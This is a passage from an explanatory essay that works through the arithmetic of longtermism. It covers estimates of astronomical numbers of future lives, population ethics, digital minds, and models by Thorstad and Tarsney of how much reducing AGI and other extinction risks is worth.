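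Bostrom answers many of these objections by limiting what he claims. The threshold shows when launching would raise life expectancy under the model's assumptions, and he says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He also deliberately leaves out the interests of future generations, which he plans to treat separately. Haggstrom calls this a motte-and-bailey, which means arguing for a bold position but retreating to a modest one when challenged. The paper does state its limits clearly, in both its title and its text. But its comparison with surgery leaves them out, and readers are more likely to remember that comparison than the list of assumptions.

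### Longer lives without AGI

If the treatment for ageing works, its benefit would far exceed that of any earlier medical technology. Giving 8 billion people 1,360 extra years each would add about 11 trillion years of life. Vaccination has saved roughly 154 million people since 1974, adding about 9 billion years if each gained 60. The treatment would add about 1,200 times as many. Discounting future years at 3 percent a year reduces the ratio to about 27, because most of the extra years are centuries away.

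Both ratios overstate AGI's counterfactual value if ordinary medicine would eventually have produced the same treatment, and Amodei forecasts that AI will achieve sooner what human biologists would have achieved anyway. Suppose biologists would take 50 years to find a treatment that gives people 1,400-year lives. At Bostrom's death rates, 29 percent of people now alive would survive until then, so average life expectancy without AGI would be about 430 years. The risk threshold for launching AGI would fall from 97 to 69 percent, or to 89 percent if the treatment took 100 years.

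More specialised AI might find treatments without the dangers of a superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that this would be a reason to wait. For a starting risk of 50 percent, the best pause would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years if other medicine cut death rates to the level he expects from superintelligence just as AGI became available. At a discount rate of 1.5 percent, it would rise to 15 years. He thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching AGI if people were confident that medicine would reduce age-related decline by 90 percent within five years.

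He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although it could change the best date more than most of the factors he models in detail. The record of AI medicines so far gives little reason to expect one soon. But if slow trials and poor data on human biology are the obstacle, superintelligence would face them too, and spending on faster trials and better biomarkers would help people alive now whether or not anyone builds AGI.

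## How estimates of future lives reach astronomical size

Giving everyone now alive a 1,400-year life would add about 11 trillion years of life. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* reaches far larger numbers by counting people who don't exist yet. Its most cautious estimate is that each second of delay in settling the nearby galaxies prevents more than 10 trillion whole lives.

### Bostrom's multiplication

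He starts with the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and estimates that it contains 10<sup>13</sup> stars. He then supposes that future engineers surround each star with machinery that turns its light into computing power. From published designs, he takes a figure of 10<sup>42</sup> operations per second for each star. A computer would need about 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second to simulate a human brain, and he assumes that the simulation would be a conscious person. The number of people who could live at the same time is

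10<sup>13</sup> stars × 10<sup>42</sup> operations per star / 10<sup>17</sup> operations per brain = 10<sup>38</sup>

If each life lasts a century, a century's delay means 10<sup>38</sup> fewer lives. A century has about 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so each second of delay means about 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> fewer lives, which Bostrom rounds up to 10<sup>29</sup>.

For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, he repeats the calculation with biological people. He supposes that an average star could support 10<sup>10</sup> of them, slightly more than live on Earth. The supercluster could then hold 10<sup>23</sup> at a time, and a second's delay would mean about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> fewer lives.

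Both calculations use the same number of stars, so the difference between them, a factor of 10<sup>15</sup>, comes entirely from how many minds each star supports. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts. If 10<sup>25</sup> simulated minds shared the whole output of a similar star, each would have about 38 watts, roughly twice what a human brain uses. Ten billion biological people need only about 10<sup>12</sup> watts of food, less than one part in 100 trillion of the Sun's output.

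The computing power needed to simulate a brain is very uncertain. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 synapses each and 100 operations per synapse per second. The result is 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, a tenth of Bostrom's figure, but the page also expresses doubt that 100 operations a second could faithfully simulate a synapse. If each synapse needed a million operations a second, a brain would need 10<sup>20</sup>, and a century's delay would lose 10<sup>35</sup> lives instead of 10<sup>38</sup>. Bostrom says the exact numbers don't matter for his purposes, only that they are huge.

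### From speed to safety

Numbers like these seem to make faster technological progress more valuable than almost anything else. Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more, because humanity could also lose this future altogether. Suppose that the settled galaxies would support a steady number of lives for T years. A delay of d years then loses a fraction d/T of those lives. Raising the chance that settlement ever happens by one percentage point gains 1 percent of them. The loss equals the gain when

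d = 0.01 × T

If the future lasts one billion years, reducing existential risk by one percentage point makes up for a delay of 10 million years, and the longer the future, the longer the delay it makes up for. Because galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom says that such a reduction is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

As humanity waits, the expansion of the universe also carries galaxies out of reach. Ord (2020) estimates in *The precipice* that this loss is only about one part in five billion a year. At that rate, it would take about 50 million years to lose 1 percent of what humanity could reach.

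The number of lives cancels out of this comparison. The break-even delay depends only on how long the future lasts, so it is the same whether the galaxies could hold 10<sup>23</sup> people or 10<sup>38</sup>. The number of lives matters when someone compares reducing existential risk with a benefit to people now alive, such as vaccination.

The same formula implies that, on the total view, AGI adds little value by making things happen sooner. If AGI brought space settlement 1,000 years sooner, it would add one millionth of a billion-year future. Reducing existential risk by one ten-thousandth of a percentage point would add as much. Almost all of AGI's value on this view, good or bad, therefore comes from how it changes humanity's chance of a long and good future. A ten-year pause would be worthwhile if it reduced existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point and brought no new dangers.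 Bostrom's 2026 paper recommends much shorter waits because it counts only people now alive, some of whom would die during a pause.

These estimates assume that a civilisation that survives the present danger would last a billion years, but it might not if other extinction risks continued.

### Later estimates

Bostrom estimates how many people could live, while Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, tries to estimate how many will, with a separate total for each stage of expansion into space.

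If people stay on Earth, Newberry expects about 10<sup>14</sup> future lives, roughly 1,000 times the number of people who have ever lived. He assumes 11 billion lives a century, based on the United Nations' projected population for 2100, and a million years of survival. Mammal species typically last between one and ten million years, and the age of our species suggests that natural disasters have less than a 1 in 87,000 chance of wiping it out in any year. People could destroy themselves much sooner, but this could shorten the future by a million years at most, while good protection against disasters could lengthen it by hundreds of millions. Newberry therefore thinks his estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

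For the Solar System, he multiplies Earth's population by about two billion, the ratio of the Sun's total output to the sunlight that reaches Earth. This gives about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> people. He assumes that this population lasts between one million and five billion years, or 2.5 billion on average, which gives about 10<sup>27</sup> lives.

Bostrom revised his estimate in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), and the LessWrong post *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment* reprints the steps. He assumes that one star in ten has a planet that people could make habitable, and that each planet is home to a billion people for a billion years. According to Pablo (2022), on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bostrom puts the number of reachable stars at 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup>. At the top of that range, the total is 10<sup>35</sup> lives, or 10<sup>58</sup> if the minds are digital.

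| Estimate | Region and period | Biological lives | Digital lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2003) | Virgo Supercluster, one century | 10<sup>23</sup> | 10<sup>38</sup> |
| Bostrom (2014) | All reachable stars, whole future | 10<sup>35</sup> | 10<sup>58</sup> |
| Newberry | Earth, one million years | 10<sup>14</sup> | 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Newberry | Solar System, whole future | 10<sup>27</sup> | 10<sup>30</sup> |
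| Newberry | Milky Way, whole future | 10<sup>36</sup> | 10<sup>45</sup> |
| Newberry | All reachable galaxies, whole future | 10<sup>45</sup> | 10<sup>54</sup> |

Most of the increase between Bostrom's two digital figures comes from counting more stars and more time. Going from 10<sup>13</sup> stars to 10<sup>20</sup> adds seven powers of ten, and going from one century to ten billion years adds eight. The other five come mainly from assuming much more efficient computers. The figure of 10<sup>58</sup> lives requires each mind to run on less than a hundredth of a watt, compared with about 20 watts for a human brain.

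Some of Newberry's numbers don't follow from his method. He says he multiplies the population of the Solar System by the number of stars in the Milky Way, which is at least 10<sup>11</sup>. That gives about 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> people, but he reports 10<sup>25</sup>. His biological totals for the Milky Way and beyond are therefore about 100,000 times too low by his own reasoning.

Newberry's overall expected total, about 10<sup>30</sup> lives, is also hard to reconcile with his table. A future with 10<sup>45</sup> biological lives would push the total above 10<sup>30</sup> unless its probability were below one in 10<sup>15</sup>, yet he thinks it would be unduly sceptical to call travel between galaxies close to impossible. His total for a very sceptical reader, who gives settlement of the Solar System a 1 in 10,000 chance and rules out settlement beyond it, is instead too high. He reports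 10<sup>28</sup> expected lives, but 10<sup>−4</sup> × 10<sup>27</sup> is only 10<sup>23</sup>. The corrected figure is still a billion times his estimate for Earth, and almost all of it comes from the 1 in 10,000 chance of settling the Solar System.

### Could anyone reach those galaxies?

The most detailed engineering study is Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013). They count galaxies rather than lives because they want to know why nobody has seen any sign of aliens. Their plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet, launch the material into orbit and turn it into more solar collectors. The added power speeds up the mining, so the machines take Mercury apart in 31 years and surround the Sun with collectors.

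This energy launches small probes towards every galaxy within reach. Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that can build copies of itself from asteroid rock. Armstrong and Sandberg think the replicator could weigh as little as 30 grams, since an acorn weighs about a gram and can grow into an oak tree. Most of a probe's mass is fuel for slowing down when it arrives.

| Rocket used to slow down | Speed (share of light speed) | Mass of probe | Galaxies within reach |
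|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion |

Launching all the probes would take at most six hours of the Sun's output. With a more conservative 500-tonne replicator it would take up to 11,400 years, which is still very short compared with the life of a galaxy. The number of galaxies reached depends heavily on the choice of rocket, with the slowest probes reaching about a thirty-sixth as many as the fastest.

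Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest parts of the plan. At 99 percent of light speed, a speck of dust can destroy a probe, so they would send 40 to each galaxy. The number needed grows exponentially with the density of the dust. If there were ten times as much dangerous dust, the farthest galaxies would need about 700 trillion probes each.

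A replicator would need AI to find an asteroid, mine it and build a factory without help from Earth, because messages would take millions of years to arrive. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that machines can eventually do any task that people can do, which would leave no weak links of the kind Jones describes. But they expect people to develop AI and self-replicating machines over the next few millennia, by one route or another. If they are right, AGI this century would only make expansion start earlier, and on the total view a head start of a few thousand years is worth very little.

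AI would also have to run the digital minds or the computers that host them, and it might help institutions last. *Weak point in "most important century"* discusses the idea that advanced AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but describes its own treatment of the idea as "pretty hand-wavy". Armstrong and Sandberg give a different reason to expect some stability. Their probes fly directly to their targets, so at most about two steps separate the original civilisation from its farthest colony, and the civilisation's values have few chances to change.

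A civilization could reach other galaxies without filling them with people. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that expansion is likely because a single motivated group could start it. One motive they list is stopping rivals from getting there first, and a government could do that with "police probes" that leave the galaxies empty. Aligned AI would not guarantee that the galaxies would be populated either, since its developers and users may not want to create trillions of strangers.

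### Evidence that the future may be smaller

Other civilisations may already occupy part of the space. Bostrom notes that the larger the region, the less confident we can be that all of it is free. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, finds that almost any plausible sighting of an expanding civilisation would mean our own expansion is limited to some degree. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggests dividing Bostrom's total by about 1,000 to allow for aliens, which would reduce 10<sup>58</sup> lives to 10<sup>55</sup>.

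The absence of visible aliens is more troubling for these estimates. If expansion is as easy as Armstrong and Sandberg calculate, probes launched five billion years ago could have reached the Milky Way from up to 388 million galaxies. The more convincing the engineering seems, the more this absence needs explaining. Intelligent life may be so rare that humanity is alone, in which case the future could be even larger than people usually think. Alternatively, civilisations may tend to destroy themselves, or long-distance travel may be much harder than it looks.

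The Doomsday Argument is a purely statistical objection. About 10<sup>11</sup> people have lived so far. If 10<sup>35</sup> people will ever live, the chance that a randomly chosen one is among the first 10<sup>11</sup> is one in 10<sup>24</sup>. We are among the first 10<sup>11</sup>, so a much smaller total seems more likely.

Newberry replies that a larger total would also give each of us more chances to exist, and that on one common assumption this exactly cancels the effect. He adds that the argument supplies only a starting estimate, which other evidence can change. The argument also implies that the expected number of lives is infinite. It gives a 10 percent chance that the total will be more than ten times the number so far, a 1 percent chance that it will be more than 100 times, and so on, and each step adds about the same amount to the average. Philosophers still dispute the argument,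 and neither side can settle how large the future will be without evidence about risks and technologies.

### Do extra lives count as benefits?

If the engineering works and 10<sup>23</sup> people live good lives in space, this is, on the total view, an enormous benefit compared with a universe in which they never exist.

The philosopher Derek Parfit drew attention to a consequence of the total view that he called the Repugnant Conclusion. A world of 10 billion people with 100 units of wellbeing each has a total wellbeing of 10<sup>12</sup>. A world of 10<sup>23</sup> people whose lives contain barely more good than bad, at a billionth of a unit each, has a total of 10<sup>14</sup>, so it is 100 times as good on the total view.

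Digital minds could turn this into a practical choice. Suppose engineers can run a simple mind that has a hundredth of the wellbeing of a human-like one but uses a thousandth of the power. The same star could then support 1,000 times as many minds, with ten times the total wellbeing. On the total view, it would be better to replace the human-like minds with simple ones.

Some defenders of the total view accept the Repugnant Conclusion. They say that a life barely worth living is still worth living, and that people can't trust their intuitions about numbers like 10<sup>23</sup>. Other philosophers add up wellbeing differently. If only the average matters, 10<sup>38</sup> extra lives at today's average add no value. If a life counts as good only when its wellbeing exceeds a threshold of, say, 10 units, then each mildly happy life at 5 units counts as a loss of 5, and adding an astronomical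 number of them would be extremely bad.

A person-affecting view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion more directly, because people who never exist miss nothing. Bostrom considers how bad extinction would be on such a view. In 2003, it would have taken about 40 years of life from each of 6 billion people, or 240 billion years in total. That is about 26 times the years of life that vaccination has added since 1974. By this measure, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point was worth 2.4 billion years of life, which is a very large benefit, but other causes could match it.

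He adds that the total could still be astronomical if some people now alive survived long enough to enjoy the resources of many galaxies. He thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below about 1 percent. A person with billions of years to live and a greatly expanded mind might benefit from far more resources than anyone could use today. But the total would be astronomical only if the benefits to each person don't level off. Someone who holds this view also has to balance safety against speed, because people who die of old age before the technology arrives gain nothing.

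Person-affecting views also have difficulties. Almost any large decision changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations it leads to a completely different set of people. Suppose a government buries nuclear waste carelessly, and the waste makes people ill 300 years later. If the government had been careful, those people would never have been born. As long as their lives are worth living, the decision has made nobody worse off, so a person-affecting view seems to give no reason to object to it.

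Many people are inclined to say that creating a miserable person is bad but creating a happy one is neutral. On this view, if 10<sup>38</sup> people lived and only one in a billion was miserable, it would be better if none of them had ever lived, because the happy lives would not offset the 10<sup>29</sup> miserable ones.

The philosopher John Broome found a problem with the claim that creating happy people is neutral. Suppose creating Ann with a good life and creating her with an excellent life are each exactly as good as not creating her. Then the two lives must be equally good, but the excellent one is clearly better for Ann. One response is that some of these outcomes can't be compared, which makes it hard to say how future lives should affect a decision.

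Bostrom argues that people don't have to be utilitarians to reach his conclusion. They could value knowledge, friendship, good character or self-expression instead of happiness, as long as they don't count one person's good for less because many others exist or because it comes later. He thinks the conclusion would still hold if they also valued something like diversity, which might grow more slowly than population, provided that some important part of what they value keeps adding up.

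How far Bostrom's argument holds depends on how quickly the value of extra lives declines as population grows. A population of 10<sup>38</sup> is 10<sup>28</sup> times as large as one of 10<sup>10</sup>. If value rises with the square root of population, the larger population is still 10<sup>14</sup> times as valuable. If value rises with the logarithm, it is only 3.8 times as valuable, and the astronomical numbers have almost no effect. The argument therefore applies to many views besides utilitarianism, but not to the average view, most person-affecting views or any view on which the value of extra people has a low ceiling.

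### Would digital minds have good lives?

The largest estimates also depend on digital minds having experiences that can go well or badly for them. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise in early 2025. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked only about minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for wellbeing. The median respondent gave a 90 percent chance that such minds are possible in principle and a 73 percent chance that someone will eventually create one. The median chance of one being created was 20 percent by 2030, 50 percent by 2050 and 65 percent by 2100.

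In the survey, people who thought digital minds were possible mostly argued that a brain's material doesn't matter as long as it works the same way. If surgeons replaced someone's neurons one at a time with chips that did the same job, it would be strange for her experience to disappear while her thoughts and behaviour stayed the same. Sceptics replied that experience might require living tissue or something no current theory describes.

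Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably includes too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. The differences between groups fit this concern. The median estimate of the chance of digital minds by 2040 was about 50 percent among researchers who study them, but only 15 percent among professional forecasters. There were only seven forecasters, though, so their answers are weak evidence.

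It is also unclear how to count digital minds. If a computer simulates the same happy century-long life a million times in exactly the same way, it may have created a million lives or only one. Caviola and Saad looked for a rule for telling one digital mind from another, but found no suitable one and left it out of their survey. Bostrom's 10<sup>38</sup> depends on such a rule, because computing power measures how much simulation a star can run, not how many different people the simulation contains.

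Even strong doubt that simulated people would be conscious leaves the expected total far above the biological figure, because the largest scenario dominates the calculation. If the chance that they would be conscious is 10 percent, 10<sup>38</sup> possible lives become 10<sup>37</sup> expected ones, still 10<sup>14</sup> times the biological figure. This doesn't make the 10 percent reliable. *If AIs are conscious, then they likely deserve moral consideration*, by the developers of one model of AI consciousness, warns against putting the model's results directly into rough calculations of this kind.

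*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* discusses digital minds that could have extraordinarily good lives or unusually great needs. They could make the world much better from an impartial point of view, but they might have stronger moral claims than humans to scarce resources. A future with an astronomical amount of wellbeing could therefore leave less for the people who built the AI.

Whether digital lives would be good matters more than how many there are. Caviola and Saad asked respondents to rate the total wellbeing of digital minds ten years after the first one, on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), where 4 is neutral. The average rating was 4.4, and 20 percent of respondents expected a negative total. Optimists thought designers would build minds that enjoy their work, or that minds could change themselves to avoid suffering. Pessimists thought companies would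 treat digital minds as tools, and that training might be painful.

Suppose 10<sup>38</sup> digital lives have a 60 percent chance of being worth one unit each and a 40 percent chance of being worth minus one. The expected total is 2 × 10<sup>37</sup> units. If both chances are 50 percent, the total is zero, and if the chance of good lives falls to 40 percent, it is −2 × 10<sup>37</sup>. A survey about a single decade can't show which of these probabilities is closest to the truth for a future of billions of years.

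## Whether effects on the far future last

A future of 10<sup>30</sup> lives affects the value of a decision today only if humanity survives to reach it and the decision still makes a difference by then. If a treaty prevents a nuclear war in 2050 but a pandemic kills everyone in 2200, the treaty has no effect on how many people are alive in the year 100,000.

### The value of one safer century

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad calculates what a safer century is worth if the danger never ends. Suppose each century of human life has the value v and carries the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − r, two centuries with probability (1 − r)<sup>2</sup>, and so on. The expected value of the future is

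v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)<sup>2</sup> + (1 − r)<sup>3</sup> + …] = v(1 − r) / r

At a risk of 20 percent, close to Ord's estimate of one in six for this century, the future is worth 4v, or four centuries like the present one. At a risk of 0.1 percent, it is worth 999v.

Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f but can't affect later risks. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v/r, counting this century and all later ones, so the benefit is f × r × v/r, or fv.

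If the risk is 20 percent, a 5 percent cut lowers it to 19 percent. Survival is worth 5v, so the one-point reduction is worth 0.05v. If the risk is 2 percent, the same cut removes a tenth of a percentage point, but survival is worth 50v, so the benefit is again 0.05v. Even removing this century's risk completely would be worth only v.

In this model, cutting the risk by a given fraction is worth the same whether the risk is high or low, although most people would expect it to be worth more when the risk is high. A higher risk means there is more danger to remove now but less future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly. A cut of a given number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing a tenth of a point is worth 0.5v when the risk is 0.2 percent, but only 0.005v when it is 20 percent.

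A twentieth of a century is still worth a great deal, about 550 million lives at Newberry's figure of 11 billion lives a century. But it lacks the astronomical multiplier that would make almost any reduction in extinction risk worth buying at any cost. A project that removed a trillionth of this century's risk would save about a hundredth of a life.

Later centuries may be worth more than this one, for example if people settle other planets. Thorstad also considers cases where the value of a century grows linearly, quadratically or cubically with time. The table applies his formulas to a 5 percent cut in this century's risk.

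| Growth in the value of a century | 20% risk per century | 2% risk | 0.2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05v | 0.05v | 0.05v |
| Linear | 0.25v | 2.5v | 25v |
| Quadratic | 2.25v | 248v | 24,975v |
| Cubic | 30v | 36,750v | 37 million v |

Growth adds little when humanity is unlikely to live long enough to enjoy it. A more lasting safety measure also adds little. With no growth and a risk of 20 percent per century, cutting that risk by 5 percent in this and every future century would be worth only 0.26v.

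### If the danger is temporary

The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils", when they have the technology to destroy themselves but have not yet learned to control it. If the risk falls after such a period, getting through it has a much higher expected value than if the risk stays high, because humanity is then likely to last much longer.

Suppose the risk stays at r for N centuries and then drops to q forever. The safe future is worth S = v(1 − q)/q to those who reach it, and the benefit of cutting this century's risk by a fraction f becomes

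fv × [1 − (1 − r)<sup>N</sup>] + f × r × (1 − r)<sup>N−1</sup> × S

The first term is at most fv. The second is the added chance of reaching the safe future, multiplied by that future's value. If the risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and 0.1 percent per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by 5 percent adds one percentage point to the chance of surviving it. Humanity then has an 80 percent chance of surviving the next century and reaching a future worth 999v. The second term is therefore 0.01 × 0.8 × 999v, or about 8v, which is 160 times the benefit when the danger is permanent.

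| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no fall) | 0.05v | 0.05v | 0.05v | 0.05v | 0.05v |
| 1% | 0.8v | 0.4v | 0.2v | 0.06v | 0.05v |
| 0.1% | 8v | 4.1v | 1.4v | 0.2v | 0.05v |
| 0.01% | 80v | 41v | 13v | 1.5v | 0.05v |
| 0.0001% | 8,000v | 4,100v | 1,340v | 144v | 0.2v |

The far future adds much expected value only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. After 50 centuries with a 20 percent risk of extinction in each, humanity would have about a 1 in 70,000 chance of still existing, so even a very safe future afterwards would add little.

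A short period of danger also reverses the surprising result that high risk lowers the value of safety work, because that result depends on high risk lasting. With two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.1 percent, a 5 percent cut in the present risk is worth about 8v if that risk is 20 percent but only 1v if it is 2 percent.

Thorstad doubts that the danger will end soon. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that wealth will bring safety because richer people should spend a growing share of their income on protection, for the same reason that Jones's imaginary society switched its AI off once it was rich enough. Thorstad objects that the danger in Aschenbrenner's model comes from consumption, whereas the largest risks come from new technology, and that safety research can create risks of its own. For example, a machine that could deflect asteroids away from Earth could also steer them towards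 it. Countries may also spend too little on protection because most of the benefit goes to other countries and later generations.

Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural risk this century at only 1 in 10,000. Thorstad finds it hard to imagine a superintelligence that conquers the Earth but can't defeat a few colonists on Mars. Wiser or more united governments would also reduce the risk, but perhaps not by enough. If a country with 5 percent of the world's population began to care equally about everyone, it would have 20 times as many people to protect, but the pessimist needs the risk to fall by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

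### How AGI could end the danger

Thorstad deliberately leaves out the argument that AI could end the time of perils. That argument is the most important one here, because AGI might arrive within decades and could affect every other risk at once.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives the main reason to think that AGI's effects on the far future could last. Human institutions change because their founders die, successors reinterpret the founders' aims, officials disobey, and rivals or rebels overthrow them. An institution run by AGI could avoid each of these. It could store an exact description of its aims, or even whole digital minds that understand them, and consult the originals whenever a new question came up. Its AI staff would not age, and it could use fresh copies to replace any that began to drift from its aims. If aligned AGI did the work of the police, the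 army and the civil service, the institution would not depend on people's loyalty. If the institution were also stronger than all its rivals, it might last for millions or even trillions of years.

Accurate storage is the easiest step to defend. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of a file, and each copy of a given digit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being corrupted in a year. If the computer restores the digit every year to the value most copies hold, the result is wrong about 3 times in a million. With seven copies, it is wrong about 35 times in a trillion.

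That protection depends on the copies' errors being independent. If the AGI misunderstood its aims, every copy would share the flaw, and comparing them would not reveal it. A single worldwide institution would also be a single point of failure. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need a risk of collapse below 0.007 percent a century, and nobody has experience building anything that reliable.

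Such an institution would also need enormous power to protect anyone. Either most of the world's major powers would have to agree to create it, or one group would have to defeat or outgrow the rest. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that extreme stability is technically feasible, which doesn't show that it will happen. The same technology could also preserve a cruel government. A permanent tyranny might suppress every risk of extinction and still be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

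A permanent institution would solve another problem that Thorstad raises in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). Each generation makes all the sacrifices for its own safety measures, but later generations get most of the benefit, so every generation is tempted to do too little. If the present generation runs a 10 percent risk, 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk to bring the average down to one in a million. AGI could hold all of them to a low risk. Thorstad asks whether it would be ethical to bind people who had no say in the arrangement, and this objection becomes stronger as enforcement becomes more effective.

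If only AGI can end the danger, never building it would be a very large loss. Suppose dangers other than AI carry a 20 percent risk of extinction each century, and aligned AGI would reduce this to 0.1 percent. The future without AGI is worth 4v, while a future with aligned AGI is worth about 1,000v. Launching AGI would then be better than never launching it, even with a 99 percent chance that it killed everyone.

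But people can also launch AGI later. Waiting ten years would expose humanity to about a 2.2 percent risk from the other dangers. If launching today has a 50 percent chance of success, the delay is worthwhile only if it raises that chance above about 51.1 percent. That gain of about 1.1 percentage points is far larger than the millionth of a percentage point calculated earlier on the assumption that nothing else threatened humanity during the delay.

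In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill extends the argument beyond extinction. He argues that events within our lifetimes are fairly likely to give people a lasting influence on the future. His summary on the Effective Altruism Forum lists AGI-enforced institutions, a global concentration of power, widespread space settlement and the first people who never age. He is not very confident that these will happen, but thinks they are likely enough to make steering them valuable.

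A lasting effect may be good or bad, and people may not be able to predict which. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* gives the example of immortality. Rulers who never died might keep their mistaken values forever, or they might learn from their mistakes and become far wiser than any mortal. Immortality could therefore narrow the range of possible futures without making the average one better.

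### Events that cancel the benefit

The philosopher Christian Tarsney includes both extinction and replacement in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023). He compares two ways to spend $1 million. A public health grant gives people 10,000 extra years of healthy life. A safety grant slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next 1,000 years. He counts only the safety grant's benefits after those 1,000 years.

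Two kinds of event can end the safety grant's effect on whether the region contains a civilisation. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the grant had saved. Or, if humanity had died out without the grant, another intelligent species might have evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere and taken its place.

If r is now the average number of such events per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e<sup>−rt</sup>. The expected benefit of the safety grant is

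p × ∫ (E + s × n(t)) × e<sup>−rt</sup> dt

Here p is the increase in the chance of survival, E is the yearly value of life on Earth, s is the yearly value of life around each settled star, and n(t) is the number of stars settled by year t. The integral adds up the benefit until the last stars burn out, in about 10<sup>14</sup> years.

Tarsney chooses mostly cautious values. He supposes that if all of humanity worked only on survival for 1,000 years, it could raise its chance of surviving by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of the total, so p is 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup>. He assumes that life on Earth is worth 6 billion healthy years annually, about as much as today. He also assumes that each star supports 300 million people on average, and that settlement starts in 1,000 years and spreads in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light.

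He doesn't choose a single value for r, because nobody knows how stable a distant civilisation would be. The table gives the safety grant's benefit as a multiple of the health grant's.

| Cancelling events per year | People settle the stars | People stay on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 0.01 |
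| 1 in 100 million | 450 billion | 1.2 |

If people settle space, the safety grant is better if r is below 0.000135 a year, or about 1.3 percent a century. If they stay on Earth, r has to be below about one event in 80 million years. Tarsney considers this threshold very demanding, since a new intelligent species might well evolve more often than that.

The results with settlement change so quickly because the settled region grows in three dimensions. If cancelling events become ten times rarer, the grant's effect lasts ten times as long, and people can reach up to 1,000 times as many stars in that time. The total benefit can therefore rise 10,000-fold, compared with tenfold if people stay on Earth.

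At Thorstad's permanent risk of 20 percent a century, the health grant would be more than 50,000 times as good as the safety grant, even with space settlement. This result depends heavily on p, which Tarsney intends as a lower limit. He also cites an estimate that $100 billion could reduce extinction risk by one percentage point, which makes p for $1 million five million times higher. The safety grant would then be about 90 times as good as the health grant, even with the same permanent risk. The comparison therefore depends as much on the cost of reducing the risk as on how long the effect lasts.

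Tarsney next allows for uncertainty about the future. He thinks it would be overconfident to give less than a 1 in 1,000 chance that humanity will settle the stars, or that r will be one in a million or lower if it does. Together these give a one in a million chance of a future in which the safety grant is 47 million times as good as the health grant. That alone makes its expected benefit 47 times as large. Adding small chances of faster travel and of digital minds around each star raises that multiple to at least 160 billion.

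The chance that a particular grant makes this difference is 2 × 10<sup>−20</sup>, which is the 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup> chance that the money saves humanity multiplied by the one in a million chance of such a stable, expanding civilisation. Tarsney concludes that the case for focusing on the far future passes his test if people are willing to maximise expected value. On some reasonable views about the world, though, the case depends almost entirely on minuscule probabilities, and accepting it may require what philosophers call fanaticism. It depends on such probabilities far less for someone who thinks that p is closer to 10<sup>−7</sup> and that a stable, expanding civilisation is more likely than not.

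He also thinks people who accept the argument should perhaps plan for thousands or millions of years rather than trillions. If r is one in 100,000, then 99 percent of the benefit arrives within about a million years.

### Three errors in the estimates

In *Three mistakes*, Thorstad argues that most estimates of the value of reducing extinction risk are still many times too high. The first mistake is to assume that people today can change the risk over the whole future. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that lowering extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives, because it adds a 10<sup>−8</sup> chance of a future with 10<sup>16</sup> lives. That future lasts a billion years, and even a 10<sup>−8</sup> chance of surviving that long requires an extinction risk of no more than about two in a million per century, roughly 100,000 times lower than the 20 percent that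 many worry about today.

The second error is to ignore other dangers. Thorstad reworks an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of what $250 billion spent on preventing pandemics would achieve. They assume the spending would cut biological extinction risk by 1 percent and that humanity would otherwise last a million years with 10 billion people. If biological risk is 2 percent a century, each year of life saved costs about 12 cents. If the total risk from all causes is 20 percent a century, the cost rises to $50. If, in addition, the money reduces biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to $250, more than the $100 or so that the best health charities need to save a year of life.

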